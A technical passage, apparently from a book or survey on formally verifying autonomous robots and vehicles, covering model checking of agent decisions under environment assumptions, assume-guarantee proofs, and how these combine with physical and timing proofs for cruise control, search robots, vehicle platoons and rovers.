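A "can" statement is not a safety guarantee, though it may sound like one. In the model, the cruise-control car can always brake at some later point, because the driver might press the brake pedal. But if the driver never presses it and the gap stays safe, the car never brakes. An engineer who wants to know whether the brake pedal works can instead check that the agent brakes every time it learns that the driver is braking. This property concerns every run, so if it holds in the model, it carries over to the real environment.

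AJPF's formulas also apply to every run, so an engineer cannot use one to state directly that something can happen. A counterexample to "this never happens" shows that it can happen in the model, but not that a real sensor will ever send the necessary input.

Other logics can express that something is possible, and for them the difference between a model and its possible environments becomes a separate research problem. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking*, compare two drinks machines. One chooses between coffee and tea by itself, and the other lets the customer choose. An ordinary model checker finds that, for both machines, it is always possible that the machine will eventually serve tea, because both have the same possible runs. But if every customer wants coffee, the second machine never serves tea.

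Module checking tests whether a property holds in every environment. It starts with a tree of all possible runs, which branches wherever the machine or a customer makes a choice. Cutting off some of the customers' branches, while leaving at least one at each choice, produces a tree that represents a different line of customers. The property has to hold in every such tree. There are infinitely many of them, so the algorithm can't check them one by one. Instead, it builds one automaton that accepts all the cut trees and another that accepts all the trees that violate the property, and then checks whether any tree is accepted by both.

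This can take much longer than ordinary model checking. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001), in *Module checking*, prove that for CTL, a common logic that can express what is possible, module checking takes exponential time in the worst case, while ordinary checking takes linear time. For properties that must hold on every run, however, the two problems have the same answer. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking Revisited*, show that this remains true when the environment cannot see some of the system's variables, just as a driver cannot see the agent's goals. An engineer who uses AJPF therefore gets an answer for every environment without a special algorithm.

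Module checking would not establish the claim about the survivor either. Suppose the robot makes no random choices of its own, so that every branch in the tree comes from the environment. Cutting branches can then leave a single run, and the robot can find a survivor in that tree only if it finds one in that run. The claim therefore holds in every environment only if the robot eventually finds a survivor in every run. That is a liveness property, and it fails because the robot might never see anyone.

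### Inputs that never come

The transfer argument covers liveness properties as well as safety properties. But many liveness properties are false in the unrestricted environment, so there is no proof of them to carry over to the real one.

In an example from Dennis and colleagues, a second robot lifts rubble off the people that the search robot finds, and keeps lifting until its sensors detect that the area is clear. They could not prove that this robot eventually believes the person is free, because the fact `clear` depends on the rubble and the sensors, and in some runs it never arrives. Forming an intention is up to the agent, and they did prove that once the robot believes there is a person at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes that they are free.

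If the environment program tossed a fair coin for `clear` at every draw, `clear` would eventually arrive with probability 1. The model checker ignores probabilities, so it also counts runs in which `clear` never arrives. This may be too pessimistic for a small pile of bricks, but some real piles are too heavy for the robot, and for those the counterexample describes what would happen.

Safety properties carry over better because the agent can often satisfy them by not acting. One of Lynch and Tuttle's candy machines accepts every button press but never dispenses anything, so it never gives a customer the wrong bar, whatever the customer does. Similarly, a car that never accelerated would satisfy the rule about safe gaps. Engineers need liveness properties to rule out such useless designs, and these are often the properties that fail in an unrestricted environment.

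Liveness is easier to prove when the agent can finish its task without further input from its environment. An earlier version of the lifting robot concluded that the person was free once it had moved some rubble, so Dennis and colleagues could prove that it would free the person after receiving a message from the search robot. Similarly, the search robot adds the belief that it is in a new square just before it sends the command to move there, so the proof that it eventually believes it has visited every square would hold even if its wheels were stuck. An agent that depends on its sensors has better grounds for its beliefs, but proving liveness may then require an assumption about the environment.

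Liveness also requires the agent to keep running. Lynch and Tuttle mainly consider "fair" executions, in which every component keeps getting chances to act. If the inspection robot's computer lost power just after the agent came to believe `too_close`, the agent would never add `stopped`, although the model checker had proved that it eventually would. A power cut can't break a safety property about the agent's commands in this way, since an agent that is switched off sends none.

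### Counterexamples that may not be real

A counterexample shows that some run in C violates the property, but that run may not be in R. Suppose a programmer changes the plan for the accelerator pedal so that it no longer requires the driver to be off the brake. An engineer then checks whether the agent ever sends the command to accelerate while it believes the driver is braking. The checker returns a run that starts with `safe`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. Every violation requires both `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes` to hold at once, because the agent's other plan for accelerating still requires both pedals to be free.

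One could dismiss this result as too pessimistic. Drivers normally use one foot for both pedals, so the programmer would be adding a condition for a situation that rarely occurs. The contradictory inputs also make the search larger, because 4 of the 16 possible sets contain both pedal facts.

But the agent knows what the driver is doing only through two sensors, and Dennis and colleagues point out that a fault in one could make their reports contradictory. If the accelerator sensor got stuck in the "pressed" position, then the next time the driver braked, the agent would receive reports of both accelerating and braking. It would be dangerous for the car to respond by accelerating, but one extra condition in the plan is enough to prevent this.

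When the facts come from separate sensors, it therefore seems sensible to treat the counterexample as real. The case for doing so is weaker if the abstraction layer derives both facts from the same reading, for example "above the limit" and "below the limit" from one speed. A broken sensor could make either fact wrong, but only a mistake in the layer's code could make both present. An engineer might prefer to check that code separately and exclude the combination.

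Păsăreanu and colleagues checked the control software for a simulated gas station. The requirement was that if customer 2 pays while customer 1 is using the pump, the pump serves customer 2 next. In the universal environment, the checker found a run in which customer 1 paid again while still pumping and so kept the pump indefinitely. The property held once they assumed that customers do not pay for their next turn during the current one. This assumption is easier to judge, since it is reasonable if the station enforces it. Otherwise, one customer can block everyone else by paying again before finishing.

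In a second program, Chiron, which manages user interfaces, the counterexample involved a component that registered for the same event twice. Chiron's specification already forbade this, so the researchers could exclude it without guessing how the environment would behave. The result still depends on the other components following the specification.

Across all their case studies, Păsăreanu and colleagues needed assumptions for 18 of 39 properties, and the other 21 held without any. Not all of the 18 involved unrealistic behaviour, because some assumptions were needed for a data-reduction technique that required certain values to enter the program only once. These were ordinary Ada programs, so the proportion could be quite different for robots. Still, the result suggests that an unrestricted environment can be a practical starting point, even though a component only has to work in specific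 environments, as Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer point out in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*.

### What "unrestricted" leaves out

The modelled environment can supply any combination of the declared inputs, but only at the moments when it draws new ones. If a real run includes an undeclared input, or an input that changes at another moment, the run may not be in C. If it isn't, the proof doesn't cover it, though the agent might still behave correctly. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) accept that there is no guarantee when the real environment departs from the model, and propose checking for such departures while the system runs.

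The most obvious reason a result might not carry over is that the list of inputs omits one, such as a percept or a message from an unknown agent. Another is that the real system may start in a different state. The checker starts the cruise-control agent with one goal and no beliefs about the road or the pedals. If the real software restarted during a journey and restored some old beliefs from memory, it could begin in a state that the checker never reached.

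The model also differs from the real environment in its timing. The environment program draws new inputs only when the agent acts or sleeps, as if reasoning took no time. Dennis and colleagues call this a simplification to limit the search. On a real road, the distance to the car in front can become unsafe while the agent is still working through a plan.

Engineers also leave out possible values to save time. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that a single satellite would eventually believe it was holding its position, even if a thruster needed repair. They allowed only the x thruster to break, because the extra conditions for the y and z thrusters made the property's automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. For the formation of several satellites, they left out thruster failures altogether. A real run in which the y thruster breaks is therefore outside C, although `broken`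 for that thruster was on the original list of inputs.

If y fails while the agent is repairing x, this could lead to a sequence of steps that never occurs in a model where only x can fail. Using the placeholder `plan` for route names did not cause this problem, because every real run still had a counterpart in the model.

The size of the model can also limit which results carry over. AJPF cannot express "for every square" directly, so the formula for the search robot names each of the nine squares in a three-by-three grid, and the result applies only to a grid of that size. For a building with a hundred squares, an engineer would have to run a larger check or prove separately that the size of the grid makes no difference.

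Leaving out a value means making an assumption, in this case that the y and z thrusters never break. Dennis and colleagues list the inputs for each satellite check next to its result, so readers can see which failures the proof does not cover.

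## How do environment assumptions lead to claims about the whole system?

Model checking can show what the search-and-rescue robot will believe and do, but a rescue team wants to know whether it will find the person in the rubble. That also depends on the robot's sensors and wheels and on the person, and the model contains none of these. Dennis and colleagues get to such claims with a rule that has three premises:

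1. The agent satisfies φ.
2. The environment satisfies ψ.
3. φ and ψ together imply ξ.

Every run of the real system has the property φ because the model checker covered it, and has ψ by the second premise. Any run with both properties also has ξ, so the whole system satisfies ξ.

The model checker establishes the first premise. The second is a claim about sensors, motors or people, so it needs support from tests or a separate analysis. The third is pure logic, so an engineer can prove it on paper or with a theorem prover. If ψ turns out to be false, the first and third premises still hold, but the argument no longer supports ξ.

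This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has an assumption about its environment and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to Amir Pnueli and calls it a central tool in model checking. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) point out that every component needs some assumption, because none will work as intended if its environment is hostile enough. Their example is a circuit that needs a 0 or a 1 on each input wire but gets a voltage halfway between the two.

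### A search robot on nine squares

On its three-by-three grid, the robot goes from one unchecked square to another until it sees a person or has marked every square as empty, and its sensor detects a person only in the robot's own square. Here φ is the earlier model-checking result that a robot which never sees anyone visits every square, as far as its own beliefs go:

(□¬B human) → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

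The first pair of brackets keeps □ from covering the whole formula. If □ covered all of it, then after every moment when the robot saw nobody, it would still have to visit all nine squares. This robot never goes back to a square it has marked as empty, so it would fail. Dennis and colleagues print the nine-square formula in this wider form, probably by mistake, since their description in words and the formula they gave to the theorem prover both have the narrower meaning.

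The assumption about the environment, ψ, has three parts:

- **Correct sensors:** at every moment, the robot believes it sees a person if and only if the two are in the same square.
- **Correct movement:** at every moment, the robot believes it is in a given square if and only if it is there.
- **A person who stays still:** there is one square in which the person remains throughout.

The claim to prove, ξ, is that the robot eventually finds the person, meaning that they are in the same square and the robot believes it sees a person. The proof starts by supposing that the robot never believes this:

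| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot never believes it sees a person | supposition |
| 2 | For each of the nine squares, the robot at some moment believes it is there | line 1 and model checking |
| 3 | The person is always in the same square, say (2,2) | the person stays still |
| 4 | At some moment t, the robot believes it is in (2,2) | line 2 |
| 5 | At t, the robot is in (2,2) | line 4 and correct movement |
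| 6 | At t, the person is in (2,2) | line 3 |
| 7 | At t, the robot believes it sees a person | lines 5 and 6 and correct sensors |

Line 7 contradicts line 1, so at some moment the robot believes it sees a person. Since its sensors are correct, the robot and the person are then in the same square, so the robot has found the person. The same steps work for the other eight squares.

Dennis and colleagues also proved this automatically with a theorem prover, the Logics Workbench. They gave each basic statement its own name, such as `ba00` for "the robot believes it is in (0,0)". That makes 28 names: nine for the robot's beliefs about its position, nine for its actual position, nine for the person's position, and one for the belief that it sees a person. The input includes no rule that the robot can be in only one square at a time, and the proof doesn't need one.

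Now suppose that the person can walk. The robot checks (0,0), finds nobody and moves on. While it checks other squares, the person walks from (2,2) to (0,0). The robot then finds (2,2) empty too, and after the ninth square it concludes that nobody is there and leaves. The model-checking result still holds, and the sensors and wheels worked correctly. But line 3 fails, and line 6 fails with it, because the person is no longer in (2,2) when the robot gets there.

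The proof needs the person to stay in one square for the whole run. Assuming only that the person is always somewhere on the grid is too weak, because it allows a different square at every moment. In the prover's input, the stronger assumption has "always" in front of each of the nine positions separately, while the weaker one has it once, in front of all nine joined by "or".

The theorem also assumes that there is a person to find. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster give a version that covers an empty building. If the sensors and motors work, the robot either finds the person or the area really is empty. This version still assumes that anyone present stays where they are.

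### Two robots and a message

The search robot can't dig, so it sends the person's position to a second robot that lifts rubble. Dennis and colleagues checked each robot separately and added an assumption about the radio link. In the formulas, B<sub>s</sub> stands for the beliefs of the searcher and B<sub>l</sub> for those of the lifter:

- Searcher: □(B<sub>s</sub> found → ◇B<sub>s</sub> sent)
- Radio link: □(B<sub>s</sub> sent → ◇B<sub>l</sub> received)
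- Lifter: □(B<sub>l</sub> received → ◇B<sub>l</sub> free)

Together they imply □(B<sub>s</sub> found → ◇B<sub>l</sub> free), which means that whenever the searcher believes it has found a person, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free.

For example, suppose the searcher believes at moment 10 that it has found someone. The first formula implies that it believes at some later moment, perhaps 12, that it has sent the message. The second implies that the lifter has the message at, say, moment 15, and the third implies that the lifter believes at, say, moment 40 that the person is free. The conclusion can begin with □ because the argument works from any starting moment. The other formulas also need the □, since without it the second would only cover a message sent at the start of the run.

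The conclusion is still about a belief, because in this version the lifter decides that the person is free once it has moved some rubble, and it could be wrong. A claim that the person really is free would need another assumption, just as the search result needed the assumption that the sensors are correct. Connecting this chain to the search result would also take one more check, because the chain starts with `found`, a belief that the searcher itself adds after seeing someone.

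In the lifter's check, the environment program replaces the searcher and may deliver a message at any draw, even if no one has been found. The result for the lifter therefore holds for any sender, so it would still hold if the searcher were completely rewritten.

### Why it is cheaper to check each robot alone

When two programs run together, each state of one can occur with many states of the other. If each robot has 1,000 states, the pair can have up to a million, while two separate checks cover 2,000 in total. Dennis and colleagues mention that separate checks also use smaller automata for the properties. A joint check needs one formula that contains both the radio assumption and the final conclusion, and this requires a larger automaton than either robot's own property. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) write in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* that separate checks can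 dramatically reduce the computation needed, and that in several cases checking the whole combination is infeasible.

Checking the lifter separately doesn't always save work. The check has to cover messages that the real searcher would never send, so it can include states that would never occur in the joint check.

This reasoning also depends on finding a short assumption. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) discusses the basic rule for two components. If one component has property P whenever an assumption A holds, and the other guarantees A, then the pair has P. Whenever the pair has P, a suitable A exists, because A can be a complete description of the second component. But then checking the first component under A is as large a task as checking the pair together. The assumption has to be much smaller than the component it replaces and still strong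 enough to prove P, and finding one by hand is hard. The two robots are an easy case because all that matters about the searcher is one kind of message.

Lamport's *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* is more sceptical about splitting proofs into parts, which adds the work of finding the assumptions and then proving that the parts fit together. For the robots this extra work is small, because the last step is a chain of three implications and a model checker does the rest.

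### Putting the assumption in the formula or in the environment

In both examples so far, the assumptions were added after model checking. Assumptions about facts such as the person's position can only be added then, because the agent program does not contain those facts. But an engineer can also use an assumption during the check if it concerns the agent's inputs.

The version of the lifter that waits for the fact `clear` needs this, because the fact may never arrive. Fisher, Dennis and Webster put the missing assumption into the formula as a condition:

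□(I<sub>l</sub> free → ◇B<sub>l</sub> clear) → (B<sub>l</sub> received → ◇B<sub>l</sub> free)

If the lifter always comes to believe that the rubble is clear after it intends to free someone, then it will eventually believe that the person is free after it receives a message. The environment program is unchanged and may still never supply `clear`, but runs where this happens no longer count as violations.

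The alternative is to change the environment program so that some inputs never occur. For the cruise-control car, an engineer could assume that the driver never presses both pedals at once and delete the input sets that contain both pedal facts, which are 4 of the 16. The formula stays short, and the checker never visits the deleted branches.

An assumption about the environment can be written as a condition in the formula or imposed by deleting branches from the environment program. If the deletions remove exactly the runs that violate the condition, both methods prove that every run satisfying the assumption has the property. A condition in the formula is part of the theorem, but readers can find a deleted branch only by reading the environment program, unless the engineer reports it next to the result.

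Deleting branches also works for only some assumptions. It can enforce "never both pedals", because a single draw can break that assumption. "The rubble is eventually clear" is a liveness assumption, so no single draw can break it and there is no branch to delete. The engineer could make the program deliver `clear` within five draws, but this is a stronger assumption, and the result would not cover rubble that takes six draws to clear.

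The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Each condition in the formula makes the property automaton larger, and in the worst case the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula. The satellite check left out the y and z thrusters because of this growth. Deleting inputs, by contrast, makes the search smaller.

Dennis's keynote, *Verifying autonomous systems*, gives figures for the cruise-control car. The property was that once the car has believed the gap to be safe, it always eventually believes either that the gap is safe or that it is braking. The restricted environment assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals. These two rules allow 10 of the 16 input sets possible in a single draw.

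| Environment | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Restricted | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The check with the restricted environment took about a quarter as long as the check with no assumption about the environment. This comparison doesn't show how long the check would have taken with the same two rules written as conditions in the formula.

For most purposes, it seems best to start with the condition in the formula and delete branches only when the check becomes too slow. The satellite study used both methods, writing conditions for events that must eventually happen and omitting the inputs for the faults it excluded.

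### Assumptions that no run satisfies

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If no run satisfies the assumption, the claim is therefore vacuously true, meaning that it is true regardless of its "then" part.

It is easy to write such an assumption by mistake. Suppose an engineer wants to say that traffic comes and goes, so that the car believes the gap is safe infinitely often and also fails to believe it infinitely often. The correct formula is

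□◇B safe ∧ □◇¬B safe

but the engineer swaps the operators and writes

◇□B safe ∧ ◇□¬B safe

Suppose an environment assumption requires that from some moment on the car always believes the gap is safe, and also that from some moment on it never does. No run can satisfy both conditions. The model checker looks for a run that satisfies the assumption and violates the property, finds none, and reports success. It would therefore confirm both that the car eventually reaches the speed limit and that it never does.

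The test for missing inputs also works here. The engineer uses the checker to try to prove that the assumption is false, and expects a counterexample. If there is none, no run of the system satisfies the assumption, so the original result is worthless.

A claim can also be vacuous without a contradictory assumption. The inspection robot has to satisfy □(B too_close → ◇B stopped). If it never believes `too_close`, the formula is true even if the robot has no way of stopping. A vacuity check replaces part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks it again. Replacing ◇B stopped with "false" gives □¬B too_close. If this also passes, the robot never believes `too_close`, so the original proof doesn't show that it can stop.

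Engineers don't need to act on every vacuity warning. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that users of model checkers do not regard every vacuous result as a problem. For instance, a rule about a broken thruster is harmlessly vacuous in a check that leaves out thruster failures on purpose. The paper also notes that checking for vacuity under some definitions takes so much computation that users may wait a long time for results of no interest.

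A vacuity check can't detect an assumption that is logically possible but physically impossible. The search robot's "correct movement" assumption comes close to being physically impossible. The robot adds the belief `at(2,2)` before it sets off, so it briefly believes it is in a square it has not reached. Taken literally, the assumption is false in every run where the robot travels to another square, so the theorem does not cover those runs.

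Here the repair is simple. It is enough to assume that whenever the robot believes it is in a square, it is there at that moment or later:

□(B at(2,2) → ◇ robot in (2,2))

and the same for the other squares. In the proof, line 5 then gives a slightly later moment than line 4. The person is still in (2,2) at that moment, so the contradiction follows as before.

### Robots that wait for each other

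The two-robot proof runs in one direction, from the searcher through the radio to the lifter. Suppose instead that the searcher sends a position only after the lifter has reported that it is ready, and the lifter reports that it is ready only after it has received a position. Each robot makes a promise that depends on the other:

- If the lifter eventually reports, the searcher eventually sends.
- If the searcher eventually sends, the lifter eventually reports.

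Each robot guarantees what the other needs, but this doesn't ensure that both events will happen, because both robots can stay silent forever without violating either guarantee.

Abadi and Lamport use two tiny programs to explain when such circular reasoning works. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and the other copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. The first program keeps c at 0 forever if d stays at 0, and the second keeps d at 0 forever if c stays at 0. The circular conclusion that both variables stay at 0 is correct. The first program also ensures that c eventually equals 1 if d eventually equals 1, and the second ensures the same for d if c eventually equals 1. But the conclusion that both variables eventually equal 1 is false, because neither ever changes.

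The difference is that "always equals 0" is a safety property, while "eventually equals 1" is a liveness property. For either variable to stop being 0, one program would have to change its variable first, violating its guarantee while the other program still met its own. "Eventually equals 1" can fail without either program violating its guarantee first.

Even for safety properties, the specification must be worded carefully. Suppose two cars are at a crossing, and each must stay out as long as the other does. Written as a plain implication, car A's specification is "if B never enters, A never enters". If A enters at moment 5 and B at moment 6, A's specification is satisfied because B entered, and B's is satisfied because A entered, yet the cars may collide. Abadi and Lamport once wrote specifications in this form, but later replaced it with a stronger condition, which requires the guarantee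 to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. Since B stayed out through moment 5, A must stay out through moment 6. The same condition applies to B, so neither car can enter first, and they can't both enter at the same moment.

McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* extends the idea to properties that require something to happen eventually. To prove one property at time t, an engineer may assume another up to time t − 1. Properties can depend on each other in a circle, but every circle must contain at least one such step back in time, so that the argument eventually reaches the start of the run.

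McMillan's example is a processor that works on several instructions at once. An instruction can finish only after its input values arrive, and these may be the results of other instructions. The proof that results always appear therefore has to assume that inputs always arrive, and vice versa. The step back in time is possible because an instruction that produces a value always enters the processor before the one that uses it. The proof holds for any number of registers and execution units. It consisted of five model-checking tasks and took 3.2 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, later used another prover, PVS, to confirm that a rule of McMillan's is sound.

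The silent robots would fail this test because neither promise refers to anything that has already happened. An engineer could fix the design by having the lifter report that it is ready when it starts up, without waiting for a message. Each position the searcher sends then depends on an earlier report, and each new report depends on an earlier position. The exchange continues as long as the radio link delivers every message and the searcher keeps finding people.

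*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that proofs using the circular rules it defines can be converted efficiently into non-circular proofs and back, so an engineer who distrusts circular arguments can avoid them. It also shows that several earlier circular rules, though sound, are too weak to prove some true properties of a combined system. The robots may therefore be working together correctly even if a proof with one of those rules fails.

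## How are proofs about controllers and timing joined to the proof about decisions?

A few simple assumptions about sensors and wheels were enough to show that the search robot finds the person. A car also needs a proof that vehicles which keep a certain distance do not collide. A model checker for agents cannot provide this proof, because its model contains no speeds or distances. Engineers therefore use one tool to check which choices the agent makes and another to prove what physically follows from such choices.

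### Two cars in one lane

In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor started with two cars, a leader and a follower, on a straight lane. Their model repeats two steps. Each car's controller chooses an acceleration, and then the cars move according to the laws of motion for at most ε seconds, where ε is the longest reaction time.

The leader can choose anything from its hardest braking, B, to its strongest acceleration, A. The follower has three options:

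- It can always brake, at a rate between b and B, where b is the weakest emergency braking that any car achieves.
- If the gap meets a safe-distance condition, it can choose any acceleration or braking within its limits.
- If it has stopped, it can stay where it is.

Loos and her co-authors used KeYmaera to prove that the cars in this model never collide if the follower starts far enough behind the leader for both to brake safely to a stop. The model limits a car's choices to three options but doesn't describe how the car decides among them, so the theorem applies to every controller that keeps to those options.

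They then extended the result to any number of cars in a lane and to any number of lanes. The larger proofs use the two-car result without proving it again, so a manufacturer with a different two-car controller would only have to redo the two-car proof.

### How large the gap must be

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v²/2b metres. In the worst case, the leader brakes as hard as it can just after the follower has decided to accelerate, and the follower notices only ε seconds later. Write v<sub>f</sub> for the follower's speed and v<sub>l</sub> for the leader's:

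1. During the reaction time, the follower covers εv<sub>f</sub> + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v<sub>f</sub> + Aε.
2. It then brakes at the weakest rate and covers another (v<sub>f</sub> + Aε)²/2b.
3. The leader covers only v<sub>l</sub>²/2B before it stops.

The gap must be larger than the first two distances together minus the third. Rearranging gives the condition in the form that Loos and colleagues use:

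gap > v<sub>f</sub>²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv<sub>f</sub>) − v<sub>l</sub>²/2B

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s², and a reaction time of 0.5 s. In that half second the follower speeds up to 31 m/s and covers 15.25 m. It needs another 96.1 m to stop, while the leader stops after 56.25 m. The gap must therefore be more than 15.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 m. If both cars braked at the same instant, a gap of more than 33.75 m would be enough. Between these two distances the follower can still avoid a collision, but only if it brakes at once.

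Dennis and colleagues omit the term εv<sub>f</sub>, the reaction time multiplied by the speed, from this condition in both the 2013 preprint and the published paper. With the numbers above, their version gives a gap of 34.1 m, which is 21 m too short. At that gap, even a follower that held its speed for half a second would hit a leader that braked at full strength.

This is probably a copying error, and the simulation may well have used the correct formula. The model checker would return the same result either way, because the simulation calculates the distance and the agent receives only the fact `safe`.

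### What the distance proof needs from the agent

AJPF explored 7,127 states in just under seven minutes and confirmed that the cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes `safe`. This result supports the claim that the car does not collide only if three more things are true.

The calculation behind `safe` has to be correct. It depends on the measured gap and speeds and on the values used for the brakes. If worn brakes reduce the follower's weakest braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the gap in the example has to be about 79 m. Dennis and colleagues state that they assume a correct calculation. Loos and colleagues assume accurate measurements and leave sensor errors to future work.

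The fact `safe` also has to reach the agent in time. The reaction time covers the whole loop of measuring the gap, working out `safe` and choosing a plan. If the loop takes 1 s instead of 0.5 s, the necessary gap grows from 55 to about 77 m. In the KeYmaera model, a chosen acceleration takes effect instantly, so an engineer would also have to allow for any delay in the brakes. AJPF does not measure time, so its proof sets no limit on how long the agent takes.

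Designers of cars that exchange data by radio face a similar choice when they set a timeout for updates. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) describes this as a trade-off between the likelihood of receiving an update and the maximum safe acceleration.

The last requirement, which is easier to overlook, is that the follower in the KeYmaera model must brake when the gap is too small, rather than hold its speed. An agent that did nothing as the gap closed would still satisfy the property "accelerates only when it believes `safe`".

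The cruise-control agent has a plan that brakes when it loses the belief `safe`, but the published property doesn't cover that plan. A programmer could delete the plan and AJPF would still confirm the property. The plan also doesn't apply to an agent that starts without `safe`. That agent only waits, even with a gap of 40 m at 30 m/s, where the distance proof requires it to brake immediately.

The agent also doesn't control how hard the car brakes, and a driver's light touch on the pedal could fall short of b.

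The property from Dennis's keynote is closer to one that could be joined to the distance proof. It requires the car to eventually believe either that the gap is safe or that it is braking. Joining the two would still require replacing "eventually" with "within the reaction time".

### Changing lanes

Dennis and colleagues also wrote an agent that follows the British rules for motorway lanes: keep left, and overtake on the right. It has seven inputs, including `safe_left` and `safe_right`. AJPF explored 8,366 states in about 23 minutes and proved that the agent changes lane only when it believes the change is safe:

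□(A<sub>car</sub> change_right → B<sub>car</sub> safe_right) ∧ □(A<sub>car</sub> change_left → B<sub>car</sub> safe_left)

In the physical model, a car that changes lane appears in the new lane, occupies both lanes for a while, and then disappears from the old one. Loos and colleagues allow it to appear in the new lane only if it is a safe distance from both the car in front and the car behind. The fact `safe_left` therefore has to mean that both gaps are safe.

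The rule requires the gaps to exist before any car enters. Merely asking the neighbouring cars to make room could fail if two cars merged at the same time, one just ahead of a third car and one just behind it. The third car would be asked both to slow down and to speed up, which is impossible.

The model also simplifies timing by letting a car enter a lane only when all cars receive fresh data and choose new accelerations. The car behind therefore starts braking at once, so the entry test uses the shorter distance, 33.75 m in the example. On a real road that car might react half a second later, so calculating `safe_left` with the longer distance would be safer.

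### Vehicles that join a convoy

A platoon is a convoy in which a professional driver steers the first vehicle and the others follow automatically, about 5 m apart. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified the agents that negotiate who may join or leave. To join in the middle, a vehicle goes through these steps:

1. It asks the leader for a place.
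2. The leader tells the vehicle behind that place to drop back, and agrees once the gap is about 17 m.
3. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand, and the agent then switches on automatic speed control.
4. When the vehicle is less than 20 m from the one in front, the agent switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
5. The leader has the gap closed again.

Some requirements concern a single agent's decisions. For example, a vehicle that never believes the leader has agreed must never start to change lane. Others concern several vehicles or timing, and AJPF can't handle those because checking the whole platoon would take too long and AJPF has no clocks. Kamali and colleagues therefore used a second model checker, UPPAAL, which works on timed automata. These are finite automata with clocks, so a transition can carry a condition such as "between 15 and 25 seconds after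 the command".

| | AJPF | UPPAAL |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | the actual code of one agent | a hand-built model of a leader and three vehicles |
| What it leaves out | all time limits | the agents' beliefs and intentions |
| Time needed | about 12 hours | less than 3 seconds |

They used UPPAAL to prove that a vehicle receives permission to join only after the vehicle that has to make room has done so. They also proved that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving between 30 and 50. The model allows 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change, and 5 to 15 seconds each for adjusting the spacing and for closing up to the vehicle in front. For joining, these durations add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so the model presumably contains further delays.

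Each tool needs a simplified version of what the other checks. For AJPF, the researchers replaced the vehicle and the radio link with versions that have no deadlines, so "the reply arrives within 3 seconds" becomes "the reply eventually arrives". This is an over-approximation, so what AJPF proves about the agent also holds with the deadlines. For UPPAAL, they replaced each agent with an automaton that has the same inputs and outputs but no internal reasoning.

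A short proof by hand then combines the results. It shows that if each agent satisfies its properties in the simplified surroundings, and the platoon of simplified agents satisfies the timing properties, then the real platoon satisfies both sets of properties. The proof requires that no property mix time with belief, as "within five seconds the agent believes it has permission" would. It also assumes that the agent's reasoning takes no time.

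The weakest point is the simplified agent, an automaton that a person built by hand. If the real agent can do something that the automaton cannot, the timing result may not apply to the real agent. To check for this, the researchers wrote temporal formulas describing the automaton's behaviour and used AJPF to confirm that the real code satisfies them. This is good evidence of a match, but it covers only the behaviour that the formulas describe. The researchers planned to generate the automaton from the code instead of building it by hand.

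The verified code also omits the platoon's procedures for handling delayed radio messages. AJPF could not verify any property when those procedures were included.

In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018) added a controller for the lane change itself. Each vehicle has a "reservation", which is the space it occupies plus its braking distance. Before changing lane, a vehicle sets a "claim" on the new space, much like a turn signal. It may turn the claim into a reservation only if the claim overlaps no other vehicle's claim or reservation. Otherwise it waits, and eventually gives up.

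The agent's exchanges with the rest of the vehicle stayed the same, so the researchers did not have to rerun most of the 12-hour checks. UPPAAL confirmed that a platoon of a leader and four vehicles could still join and leave within the old time limits. To show that reservations never overlap, the researchers reused an earlier proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. That proof assumes that every vehicle, including those outside the platoon, keeps its distance and follows the rule about claims. This would be a strong assumption on a public motorway, because ordinary cars with human drivers do not set claims.

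### A different tool for each module

The simulated Mars rover that Rafael Cardoso and colleagues checked in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* drives between three waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and keeps its arm and mast closed in strong wind. Each tool established something different:

- With AJPF, they proved that after the agent sends the rover to a waypoint, it eventually believes it is there.
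- With Dafny, they proved that the agent chooses no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready, and that the rover is never at waypoint B while the radiation there is too high.
- With FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes, they checked that every command reaches the right part of the rover and eventually gets a result.

The AJPF result also depends on the environment eventually reporting the rover's arrival, unless the agent adds that belief itself. The Dafny proof is about a separate model of the agent's decisions, and the study does not prove that this model matches the agent's code. Cardoso and colleagues left the task of linking the results for future work.

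Several of the same researchers took up that work with a rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, which they last revised in August 2026, give each module a contract, made up of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. They then checked each module in whatever way suited it:

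| Module | What it does | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
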